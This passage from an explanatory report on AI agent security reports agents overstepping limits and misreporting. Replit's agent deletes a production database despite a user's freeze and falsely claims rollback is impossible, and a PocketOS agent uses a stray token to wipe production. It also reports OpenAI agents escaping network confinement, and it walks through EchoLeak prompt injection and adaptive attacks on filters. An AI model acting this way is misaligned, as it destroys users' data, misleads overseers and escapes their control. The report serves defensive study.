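Ravia calls the missing boundary an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He argues that a precise name helps people build defences, as it did when engineers separated stack overflows from other memory errors and developed a specific protection against them. The definition also lets defenders check a message's source as well as its wording. A program can record that a passage came from outside the company and restrict what happens next, as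 taint tracing does.

According to the published description, the steps run in a fixed order and the model doesn't choose any tools. That would put this use of Copilot near the bottom of NVIDIA's autonomy scale, and arguably makes it more an assistant than an agent. An analyst could have drawn the whole path on one page, and the danger came from the data and components along it.

A reviewer checking a list of Copilot's tools might not have spotted the danger either. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send an email by itself, so the list would have had no "send" function. Data could instead leave through the program that displayed Copilot's answer.

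### The safeguards on the path

Microsoft had placed several safeguards along this path, and the researchers' attack got past all of them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Stop messages that contain instructions for the model before the model reads them | A trained model, and so an unpredictable region |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites from the answer | Ordinary code |
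| Content security policy | Limit which servers the employee's browser may contact | Ordinary code |
| Source references | Show the employee which documents the answer drew on | Depends partly on the model's output |

Microsoft relied on the classifier as a safeguard, but the classifier was an unpredictable component. Its developers could not list every message it would let through. Ravia explains that injected instructions can vary endlessly in subject, phrasing, tone and language, while good examples for training a classifier are scarce.

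*The Attacker Moves Second*, a study described by Willison (2025) in *Prompt injection*, suggests that testing a defence on known attacks can make it look much more effective than it is. Its 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, adapting their attacks to each one. Four of the defences were filters comparable to Microsoft's classifier. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these filters between 0 and 26 per cent of the time, but automated adaptive attacks succeeded between 71 and 94 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with a $20,000 prize fund, in which the 500 participants defeated every defence. Microsoft's classifier was not among the four filters, so the study is only indirect evidence about Copilot.

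Even a filter that performs as advertised may not be enough. If it stops 95 per cent of attempts and an attacker sends 20 different messages, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). This assumes that the attempts are independent, and an attacker who learns from failures would do better.

The link filter and the content security policy failed in a more conventional way. Engineers can read the rules of both, work out what those rules allow and close a gap once they know about it. Doing so removes one way for data to leave, but it doesn't create the missing boundary in the context window.

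Reddy and Gujral would create that boundary by restricting Copilot's access to text based on where it came from. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and use outside messages only when the employee asked for them. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. In their table of remedies, however, they mark this one as failing against the final leak, perhaps because they rated it against each step separately. They ran no experiments, so these ratings are based on reasoning rather than tests.

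The discoverers contradict each other on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. According to the page for customers, however, companies can configure Copilot to ignore outside email. The setting may have come later, since Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches added such options. A company that uses it no longer gets answers based on emails from its clients and suppliers.

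### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted content. David C considers the comparison dangerous and warns in a December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre that engineers who accept it may expect a similar fix.

Suppose a website lets staff look up invoices by customer name. With a parameterised query, the developer writes the database command with a placeholder for the name, and the database treats whatever fills the placeholder only as a name to look up. This protection doesn't depend on recognising hostile input, so it works equally well on input nobody has seen before.

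A model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, because it reads the developer's instructions, an outsider's email and any markers meant to separate them as one sequence of tokens. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications. A candidate can hide an instruction in a CV, and the model may follow that instruction instead of assessing it as part of the CV.

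Another, practical reason the fix doesn't transfer is that Copilot has to interpret an email to summarise it, whereas a database can look up a name without interpreting it. Keeping the email's text away from every model would therefore prevent Copilot from summarising it. Some newer designs, such as CaMeL, instead separate instructions from data in the program around the model.

Developers built databases into websites for years before most of them dealt with SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults have since made the flaw rare. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies add language models to most of their software without designing for prompt injection, and this time no equivalent of the parameterised query is available.

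He therefore recommends judging a system by the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the model's tools. For Copilot, that means asking what an outsider could do with the employee's search function and a way to send out the results. If the risk is still unacceptable after a company adds controls, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model. He also advises logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the failures may reveal them.

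### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a simpler design rule, which is to avoid giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward all at once. An agent with all three is open to data theft. Invariant Labs looks for the same combination in a data leak.

Copilot had all three. It could read the employee's files and mail, some of that mail came from strangers, and displaying an answer could trigger a request to an outside server. Someone applying the rule before 2025 could have identified the danger without knowing which safeguard would fail.

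However, that person would have had to recognise that data could leave Copilot. The link filter and the content security policy were meant to prevent this, so a reviewer who trusted them could have concluded that Copilot had only two of the three properties and met the rule. Willison warns that a tool can pass data out in almost limitless ways, including through a link that the user might click. It is therefore safer to assume that data can get out until someone has shown otherwise.

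Willison lists more than a dozen cases before EchoLeak in which researchers showed the same kind of data theft in real products, including ChatGPT in April 2023, Google Bard in November 2023 and Slack in August 2024. Reddy and Gujral, by contrast, write that such attacks were largely considered theoretical before EchoLeak. Willison's list doesn't contradict Aim Labs' narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used product that needed no specific action by the user and put no limits on what could leak.

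Vendors fixed almost all of the earlier cases promptly, usually by blocking the outbound channel. That fix requires one company to control the whole product, so it doesn't protect an employee who combines tools from several MCP publishers.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, extends Willison's idea beyond data theft. Its other model is a rule that Google's Chromium browser project adopted in 2019 for code that handles untrusted input. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session:

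- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates with the outside.

If a task needs all three, Meta's rule is that the agent shouldn't run without a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule applies until researchers find a dependable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email bot much like the assistant in the earlier examples. The table applies the same choices to Copilot.

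| Property removed | Meta's email bot | Copilot | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy input | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Ignores mail from outside the company | Help with messages from new contacts |
| B: sensitive access | Runs in a test environment without private data | Has no access to company files or mail | Most of the product's purpose |
| C: changes and outward communication | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Displays answers that can't contact any outside server | Unattended replies to strangers, and outside content in answers |

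For Copilot, removing C would disrupt users the least, because an employee who wants a summary of her mail rarely needs it to connect to another company's server. Removing A would also have stopped EchoLeak, but it would be more disruptive for anyone who works with clients.

An agent may also switch from one pair to another during a session. For example, it could start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose its outward connections before opening internal files. Text from the internet would remain in the context window and might still mislead the model, but the agent could no longer send the files anywhere.

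### Agents that follow the rules and still do harm

Suppose the email assistant can read all of the employee's mail and delete spam, but cannot communicate outward. It lacks one part of the trifecta, yet a stranger's message could still lead it to delete a client's contract. Willison acknowledges that his rule covers only data theft, and he welcomed Meta's Rule of Two because it also covers changes an agent makes. Under the Rule of Two, this assistant has all three properties and needs supervision.

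Willison then found a problem with Meta's rule. The original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", including untrustworthy input with the power to change things. An agent that reads public comments and corrects a company's help pages, with no private data, seems to have only those two properties. A malicious comment might still lead it to publish a fraudster's phone number as the company's support line.

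Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, even one that holds no private data. An agent without B may act freely only where nothing important depends on the result, such as in an isolated test environment. On that reading, the help pages are a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

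The reply answers the example but makes the rule harder to apply. Before a team can count the properties, it has to decide what is sensitive by working out what harm each system could cause. A team that thinks only of passwords and customer records will probably leave out the help pages.

Prompt injection can still cause harm after C is removed. Suppose Copilot can display answers but can't communicate externally or change anything. An employee asks for a supplier's bank details, and a stranger's email leads the model to give the wrong account. She copies the number into the payment system and sends $40,000 to a thief. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the lower-consequence results of prompt injection. That may be true of most wrong answers, but this one leads to a $40,000 loss. Because the employee carries out the harmful action, the payment system should check the account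 against the supplier's record.

Removing A doesn't prevent mistakes. An agent that reads only internal documents can misunderstand one and delete the wrong records without any attacker. OpenAI therefore advises companies to use authorisation controls that hold even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. An attacker can also break into the account of a friend on the email bot's list of trusted senders, and the bot will then treat the attacker's messages as trustworthy.

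Meta responds to such cases by saying that the rule is a minimum. The rule is meant to prevent the most serious results of prompt injection, and Meta doesn't claim that it deals with an agent's mistakes, invented facts or excess permissions. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it, and warns that a design that follows it can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

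This is a fair defence of the rule if teams treat the rule as a minimum. A team can apply it in a few minutes, before anyone has found a particular attack, and it would have singled out a product like Copilot for closer review. An unsupervised agent with all three properties has a known structural weakness, but passing the check doesn't show that an agent is safe, since one with two of the properties may still be dangerous for reasons the rule doesn't cover.

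The original email assistant fails the check and also triggers a warning in toxic flow analysis. If the company responds by limiting unattended replies to trusted recipients, it should draw up the list of those recipients in advance. If the rule allowed replies to whoever had just written, an attacker could receive the stolen data by emailing the assistant.

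## CaMeL: designing as if the model will be fooled

There are two ways to protect an assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches private files and sends replies. The model's developer can train it to ignore injected instructions, so that fewer attacks succeed. The developers of the surrounding program can also assume some attacks will succeed and restrict what a fooled model can do. CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, takes the second approach.

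### How often injections fool current models

The system cards that developers publish with new models report how well training works. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives results for several kinds of work. Some runs left out Anthropic's safeguards against injection. Others added probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test also added a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

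| Test | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 37 scenarios, fixed attacks | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each by an automated attacker | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.80%, in 36 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts at each by an automated attacker | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios |
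| Browser use | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts at each | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | None |

These rates depend on the attacker as much as on the model. Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked. A weaker version of that attacker succeeded in only 9.26 per cent of attempts against the same model. Anthropic considers the coding test highly permissive, because real attackers rarely know the system they are attacking and risk being detected each time they try. The browser test was easier for the model because its attacks came from tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is therefore weak evidence of how the model would fare against an attacker who studies the current safeguards.

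Every successful coding attack went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity content sends the requests it flags to that model, and it flagged about 64 per cent of all requests in the test. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A company that pays for a resistant model may therefore get a less resistant system, because the filter sends some of its requests to the older model.

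Other developers' models did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of them, and 24 to 53 per cent of the time against most of the rest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

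A low attack success rate may still not be enough. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts against one target are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100, so attacks evidently keep failing in some scenarios, however often the attacker tries. But an attacker can also send one message to each of 10,000 companies, and at a 1 per cent success rate about 100 of their assistants would obey it.

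Researchers have defeated many published defences against prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each one. CaMeL is therefore designed to protect the system even if untrusted text completely fools the model.

### A planner, a reader and an interpreter

CaMeL stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes it as combining two older ideas, the "Dual LLM pattern" and information-flow control. The Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates the model that plans and acts from the model that processes untrusted text. Information-flow control labels data by its source, as taint tracing also does.

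The planner is a language model that receives the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but never an email, a web page or any other outside text. It writes a short program to carry out the request.

The reader is a second language model that extracts facts from outside text when the program needs them, such as a date from a message. It has no tools, so a stranger's instructions in that text can change its answers but can't make it take actions.

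The interpreter is ordinary code that runs the planner's program line by line. It calls the tools, gives text to the reader and stores the answers as variables. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small Python function that decides whether the call may go ahead with these values.

To make that decision, the interpreter attaches labels to every value. In simplified form, S(v) is the set of sources that a value v came from, and R(v) is the set of people who may read it. When the program combines values a and b, the result's sources are S(a) ∪ S(b), all the sources of both, and its readers are R(a) ∩ R(b), only the people who may read both. These labels are the "capabilities" in the name. They resemble the tokens in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because the permission travels with the data and no longer depends on which program is handling it.

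### A document and an address in the meeting notes

Suppose the employee writes, "Send the client the proposal she asked for at our last meeting. The file name and her address are in the meeting notes." The company's policy for the send tool allows document d to go to recipient r only if the employee supplied r herself or r is in R(d). Otherwise, the interpreter prompts her to decide.

1. The planner writes a program that opens the notes, has the reader extract a file name and an address, fetches that file and sends it to that address.
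2. The interpreter opens the notes and labels their text with the notes as its source.
3. The reader returns a file name and an address. The interpreter stores both under the same label, and the planner sees neither.
4. The interpreter fetches the proposal. According to its label, only the employee and two colleagues may read it.
5. The program asks to send the proposal. The address came from the notes, and it belongs to none of the three permitted readers, so the interpreter pauses and shows the employee the address and where it came from.

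Suppose someone outside the company can edit the notes and has replaced the client's address with their own. The injected text can't add a step, such as a search for the payroll file, because the planner wrote the program before anything opened the notes. But it can still change the values the program uses. With Willison's pattern alone, the proposal would go to the attacker even though the plan was sound. CaMeL's labels prevent this. Substituting the payroll file's name wouldn't work either, because that file's label doesn't list outsiders among its readers.

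The interpreter also pauses when the notes are accurate, because the real client isn't a permitted reader of the proposal. It can't tell a correct address from a false one, so the protection depends on the employee reading the address before she agrees. The company could avoid many of these questions by having the program take addresses from its customer database and writing a policy that accepts addresses from that source.

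CaMeL also reduces over-tainting, because a stranger's message taints only the values derived from it. If a stranger proposes lunch, the reader can draft an answer from that message alone. The stranger may read his own message, so he is in R(d) for the draft, and the reply can go out without approval. If the draft also drew on a private contract, he would no longer be in R(d), and the interpreter would block the reply.

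### Results on AgentDojo

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs released AgentDojo, a benchmark for such defences. It has 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel systems, and 629 tests that each combine a task with an injection hidden in data the agent reads. Code checks both whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal, so a defence can't score well just by refusing to do anything.

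*AutoDojo* (2026) tested an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, on three of AgentDojo's four systems. The model completed 63.2 per cent of tasks when nobody interfered, and injections succeeded up to 50.4 per cent of the time.

In the final version of *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL, which they designed, completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. CaMeL also costs more per task, because it uses two models and the planner has to try again when its program fails. Debenedetti also led the work on AgentDojo, so independent tests of CaMeL are especially useful.

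*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reported a less favourable test, which reran CaMeL with its policies on and off. CaMeL blocked every attack with the policies on, but its usefulness fell sharply. Turning them off allowed more tasks to succeed, along with some injections. The loss of usefulness can therefore differ from about seven points, depending on the models, the policies and perhaps how a test treats a request for approval when no person is there to answer it.

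Part of the loss arises because CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's result before seeing it, so it needs to know the exact format in advance. An ordinary agent can look at the result first and then work out what to do with it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, found that the tool descriptions in AgentDojo and another benchmark left out this format. CaMeL became reasonably useful only after the researchers added full descriptions of what each tool returns. They regard this as a modest job that a team does once for each set of tools. That is plausible for a company's own tools, but the job is harder for an employee who connects to MCP servers that strangers wrote and may change.

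### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that injected text can't change the plan and that a value can't reach a tool in a way the policy forbids. The guarantee holds for any wording and any number of attempts, since it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It assumes that the interpreter has no relevant flaw, that the policies are right and that the user's request is trustworthy. The last assumption can fail when an employee pastes a stranger's email into her request, because the planner then reads untrusted text.

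*The LLMbda Calculus* explains why two injections still counted as successes in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document that contained the attacker's details. CaMeL's designers say the system is not meant to prevent such cases. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the quotation happened to contain the text that AgentDojo's checker treats as proof of a successful attack.

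Three other systems based on information flow, including the one by Costa and colleagues, leave much the same cases unsolved. *The LLMbda Calculus* concludes that these cases are a limit of the whole approach rather than a weakness in one design. Labels record where a sentence came from and who may read it, but not whether it is true or whether the user was wise to rely on it.

The reruns also revealed a way around the separation. AgentDojo includes a task that requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't know what those instructions would be, so it wrote a program with a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to select the branch. That restored the stranger's control over the plan, and with the policies off, the injections succeeded. Keeping outside text away from the planner therefore isn't enough if the planner writes a program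 that uses that text to decide which tools to call.

### Successors that keep more of the usefulness

*The LLMbda Calculus* also presents RANDORI, a newer design that tracks information flow. In the paper's tests, RANDORI combined near-perfect security with the usefulness of an undefended agent, while CaMeL had to give up one or the other. If other teams reproduce this result outside the benchmark, CaMeL's loss of usefulness will look like a limitation of an early version. Simulated banking and travel tasks do not test how an agent handles a real company's files, which have missing labels and unwritten exceptions.

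Another extension, *CaMeLoT*, adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs. The expense agent's rule that validation must come before payment is one such rule. Checking it in advance would prevent a policy from stopping the agent halfway through a job.

### The decisions that remain with people

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies. A rule for sending mail is fairly easy to state, but a company may have hundreds of tools, and each one that matters needs a rule suited to what it does. CaMeL enforces policies as written, so if a policy lets any colleague receive any file, CaMeL will allow a leak to the wrong colleague.

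The interpreter must also control every route by which data can leave. In EchoLeak, data could leak when a program displayed an answer, so a version of CaMeL for the affected product would need a policy for displaying text as well as sending it.

A strict policy produces more questions for the user, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many harmless prompts. CaMeL has an advantage over a system that asks about every action because it can limit its questions to values that break a rule. When it does ask, the outcome still depends on the user's attention.

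False content can cause harm even when the plan is intact and no policy is broken. As with Copilot, a summary can repeat false bank details supplied by a stranger and lead the employee to pay the wrong account.

CaMeL is also a poor fit for work in which the agent has to discover what to do along the way. A coding agent might open a bug report, find that the bug depends on another one and decide to investigate that too. Its next step depends on untrusted text, as a good human programmer's would. The planner can't make that choice without seeing the report, but if it sees the report, the text could mislead it.

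### The model as an untrusted component

CaMeL applies a broader argument about where security should come from. A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. In a conventional computer, it includes the hardware, the core of the operating system, and a reference monitor, which checks each request against a policy and allows or refuses it.

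*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that many agents have made the language model a central part of that trusted base. If a developer relies on training a model never to reveal a password, the model is acting as the reference monitor. But the model is opaque and probabilistic. The paper contrasts this with a processor that stops data from running as code. Programmers can build on that protection because it works every time, and could build little on one that worked at random.

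Christodorescu and colleagues give three reasons why a monitor that is right 99 per cent of the time is much worse than one that is always right. An attacker can look for the remaining 1 per cent and use it repeatedly. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small program will always enforce a policy, but nobody can prove this of a language model. And because a model responds to small changes in its input, attackers can use automated search to find harmful text that looks harmless. They think that provable defences built on such a monitor may be impossible.

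*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which several of the same researchers wrote, turns this diagnosis into a rule that the model should not be part of the trusted base. Designers should treat the model the way an operating system treats a potentially hostile program, and use controls outside it to enforce the properties that must always hold. These controls don't depend on why the model misbehaves, so the same check stops a forbidden payment whether an attacker, an ordinary error or a flaw in the model's goals led to the request.

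The researchers support the rule with eleven attacks on real agents, including products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. In one, text from an untrusted page entered ChatGPT's long-term memory and caused the app to leak later conversations. The app treated its memory as a trusted record of the user's wishes but let outsiders write to it. In another, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly let one such command run without approval.

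The researchers judged that all eleven attacks involved a failure to control where information could flow, and that in at least six the agent had more access than it needed. Only two depended on a person's mistake. This pattern favours designs like CaMeL, but the researchers chose the sample themselves. They explain how their principles could have prevented the attacks but did not rebuild the products to test this.

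### Problems the researchers admit

Christodorescu and colleagues describe many difficulties, beginning with the policy that sets an agent's permissions. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's needs change with each request. In their example, a developer tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else in the developer's account. If the developer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write. Something has to work out the new permissions, and by then the agent's context window contains text from strangers.

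A language model could write a policy for each request, but that would bring an unpredictable component back into the trusted base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes having software translate the user's words into formal rules and then verify the translation. The two versions should agree on every action the agent could take, but no program can fully check this because ordinary language is ambiguous. "Don't share sensitive data" has no exact meaning until someone decides which data are sensitive, and the answer can depend on who is asking. The paper lists building a translator whose errors stay within a known limit as an open problem.

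A policy also has to apply to actions that match its terms. "Don't email the contract to outsiders" makes sense for a tool called "send email", but makes little sense for an agent that operates a computer through individual clicks and keystrokes. CaMeL avoids this problem by assuming that its tools have meaningful functions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe another approach, ceLLMate, which controls browser agents by checking the requests that the browser sends to websites. A policy about purchases can be applied there because a purchase eventually becomes a request to the shop, whatever the agent clicks.

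Over-tainting also remains a problem inside any single model, because its output has to carry the labels of everything it read. The researchers suggest measuring influence instead, for example by removing one document and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. That would give finer labels, but they would be estimates rather than certain.

Useful work also requires exceptions. An employee may want to release part of a confidential file, or let the agent follow a supplier's technical instructions. Security engineers have long had procedures for both but have struggled to decide safely who may use them. A digital signature on the instructions would prove only where they came from.

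### Could a capable agent break out?

One objection is that if models keep improving, they may learn to defeat the mechanisms that confine them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this objection seriously because something similar has happened. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards turned off, agents used a shared package-download service to get around limits on their network access. The service also let separate runs communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents compromised systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them.

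The researchers reply that the confinement failed because it was incomplete. It blocked direct connections but let the package service make requests on the agents' behalf, another case of the confused deputy. This diagnosis is fair and shows engineers what to repair. It is less reassuring for a company that wants to know whether its own boundary is complete, because almost any breakout can be explained afterwards as a missing check. They admit that such boundaries are hard to build, especially around large services with many functions.

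Explicit rules do have advantages that training lacks. An auditor can read a rule and see why it blocked a payment, and engineers can check it against a specification without waiting for an attack. If enforcement works, adding a restriction never permits something that was forbidden before, whereas retraining a model to resist one kind of attack may introduce a new weakness elsewhere.

### Why train the model as well

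Training the model is still worthwhile. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences inside the model can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks, and that outside controls add expense, slow the system down and make it less useful. A model that ignores most injections triggers fewer policy violations, so the employee gets fewer questions and can give each one more attention. Training also helps where labels can't, because only a reader with good judgement can warn the employee that the bank details in a summary look wrong.

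Several products now combine both. Claude Code has a model that assesses proposed actions, along with permission rules and optional limits that the operating system enforces. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat its probes and its action classifier separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is more cautious about stacking one model on another, and cites research in which attacks developed separately for each component got past the combination.

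An attacker who keeps trying can eventually get past a trained model that resists 99 per cent of attempts. But no number of attempts will get payroll files sent to outsiders if the company's policy forbids it and the interpreter enforces that policy correctly. The company should therefore use fixed rules for the few actions where a mistake would be unacceptable, and rely on the model's judgement for the many small decisions that no one could write rules for.

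## Excessive agency: the Replit database deletion and the guidance on permissions

Actions such as deleting a live database need a fixed rule. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted one after its user had told it to change nothing. Nobody is known to have attacked the system or planted hostile text in it, so the case shows how much damage excessive agency can do without prompt injection.

### The user's account

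Replit's service writes software from plain-language requests and hosts the result. Jason Lemkin spent nine days using it to build an app for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software companies. The app's production database, which holds the data a live product depends on, contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

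Lemkin had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze". In a conventional software company, the people who run the release system can enforce a freeze by blocking all changes. Replit offered no such control, so Lemkin could only type the order to the agent. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters and connects them with the freeze. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the warnings follow a complaint that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear how many warnings concerned the freeze.

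Lemkin reported the deletion on 18 July. The agent had direct access to live data while developing the app, because Replit used a single database for both testing and live use. Lemkin had not realised this.

When he asked for an explanation, the agent generated an admission that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked after a query returned no data. SaaStr repeats the claim that panic was the cause. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, so the empty query is at most a lead to check in the logs.

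The agent also sent Lemkin messages wrongly stating that Replit could not roll the database back and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollback, and that its false claim nearly prevented the recovery.

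Lemkin kept using the service. On 20 July he tried to impose another freeze, and he reported that the agent broke it in the first exchange of the day.

### The company's account

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, which was "[u]nacceptable and should never be possible", and acknowledged the complaints about the freeze. The post, as quoted by Fortune, therefore confirms the deletion. Lemkin's account is the source for the number of records, the number of warnings and the agent's false statements about recovery.

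Masad announced separate databases for development and production, improvements to rollback, and a mode for planning with the agent without risking code. SaaStr adds that Replit gave the agent access to its internal documentation so it could show users the right way to recover data.

By late 2026, Replit's documentation described tighter limits. The agent can edit the development database but not the production one, and it can access live data only through a read-only copy. If the agent deletes a column in the development database, that change can still reach production when the user publishes a new version. First, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of production, and waits for approval. Users still have to read the changes before approving them, because if someone renames a column and doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the data in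 it is lost.

These limits apply to the production database that Replit manages. An app can also use another supplier's database through login details stored in the project, and what the agent could do to that database would depend on the access those details give.

### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP's three root causes of excessive agency were all present.

| Excess | In the Replit case | What would have limited the damage |
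|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Lemkin wanted to keep asking questions during the freeze, but the agent could still run commands that delete data | Only tools that read, for as long as the freeze lasts |
| Permissions | A development session could change live data | A separate database for development, and no login that can change the live one |
| Autonomy | The agent deleted the data without asking anyone | A person's approval before any deletion from the live database |

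The excess permissions mattered most. With separate test and live databases, the live records would have survived even if the agent had kept the same tools, ignored the same orders and asked nobody for approval. Cutting functionality would have helped during the freeze but not before it, because an agent that builds an app must be able to change a test database. Requiring approval would have helped only if Lemkin understood the request.

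OWASP would classify the false statements about recovery as misinformation rather than under any of the three causes. The remedy is a recovery procedure that the company has tested without the agent's help. Lemkin told Fortune that in future he would challenge such a statement. That is sensible, but a less persistent user might have given up on the data.

### Why the freeze did not hold

An access control is a check that a separate component makes before an action takes effect. If an agent's database login is read-only, the database rejects any deletion requested through that login, whatever led the agent to request it.

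Lemkin's order to freeze changes was text in the model's context window. The model processed it along with his other requests, the code and the results of earlier commands to produce its next action. Nothing outside the model checked whether that action complied with the order. Giving the order eleven times may have made the model more likely to follow it, but did not change the agent's access to the database.

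Replit's planning mode is an access control if the program withholds every tool that can make changes, but it is just another instruction if the program only adds a sentence asking the model to plan. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

Instructions are still useful, because they tell the model what the user wants and probably prevent many mistakes.

### A domain token at PocketOS

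On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found a token for PocketOS's account with the hosting company Railway in an unrelated file. A token is a string that programs use like a password.

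PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab confirms this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the broad one was the easiest to create. On both accounts, the agent was able to cross from staging into production because it could read a file containing the token. Railway later recovered the data.

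The case fits OWASP's definition. The agent could run general commands when it needed only to work on staging, the token allowed far more than domain changes, and nobody had to confirm the deletion. It is a clearer example than the OpenAI agent's hack of an Australian Medicare statistics portal (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*), because the PocketOS agent used a valid token.

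PocketOS had never knowingly given the agent power over production. A review of the agent's official tools might have missed the danger, so a team also has to search for every credential the agent can read and check what each one permits.

### What six cyber agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* came out in May 2026, the month after the PocketOS deletion. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with two agencies from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It sorts the risks of agents into five groups and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

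| Group | Concern | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone else uses its identity | An attacker gains the powers of a procurement agent |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | A customer-support agent keeps relying on old authorisations after an attacker compromises one of its components |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in a way its developers did not intend, or someone manipulates it | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs, because an insider slipped that into a request |
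| Structure | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents pass an unclear task back and forth until the system runs short of resources, then accept each other's false output |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which decision caused the result | Several agents contribute to a mistaken payment, and scattered logs hide how it happened |

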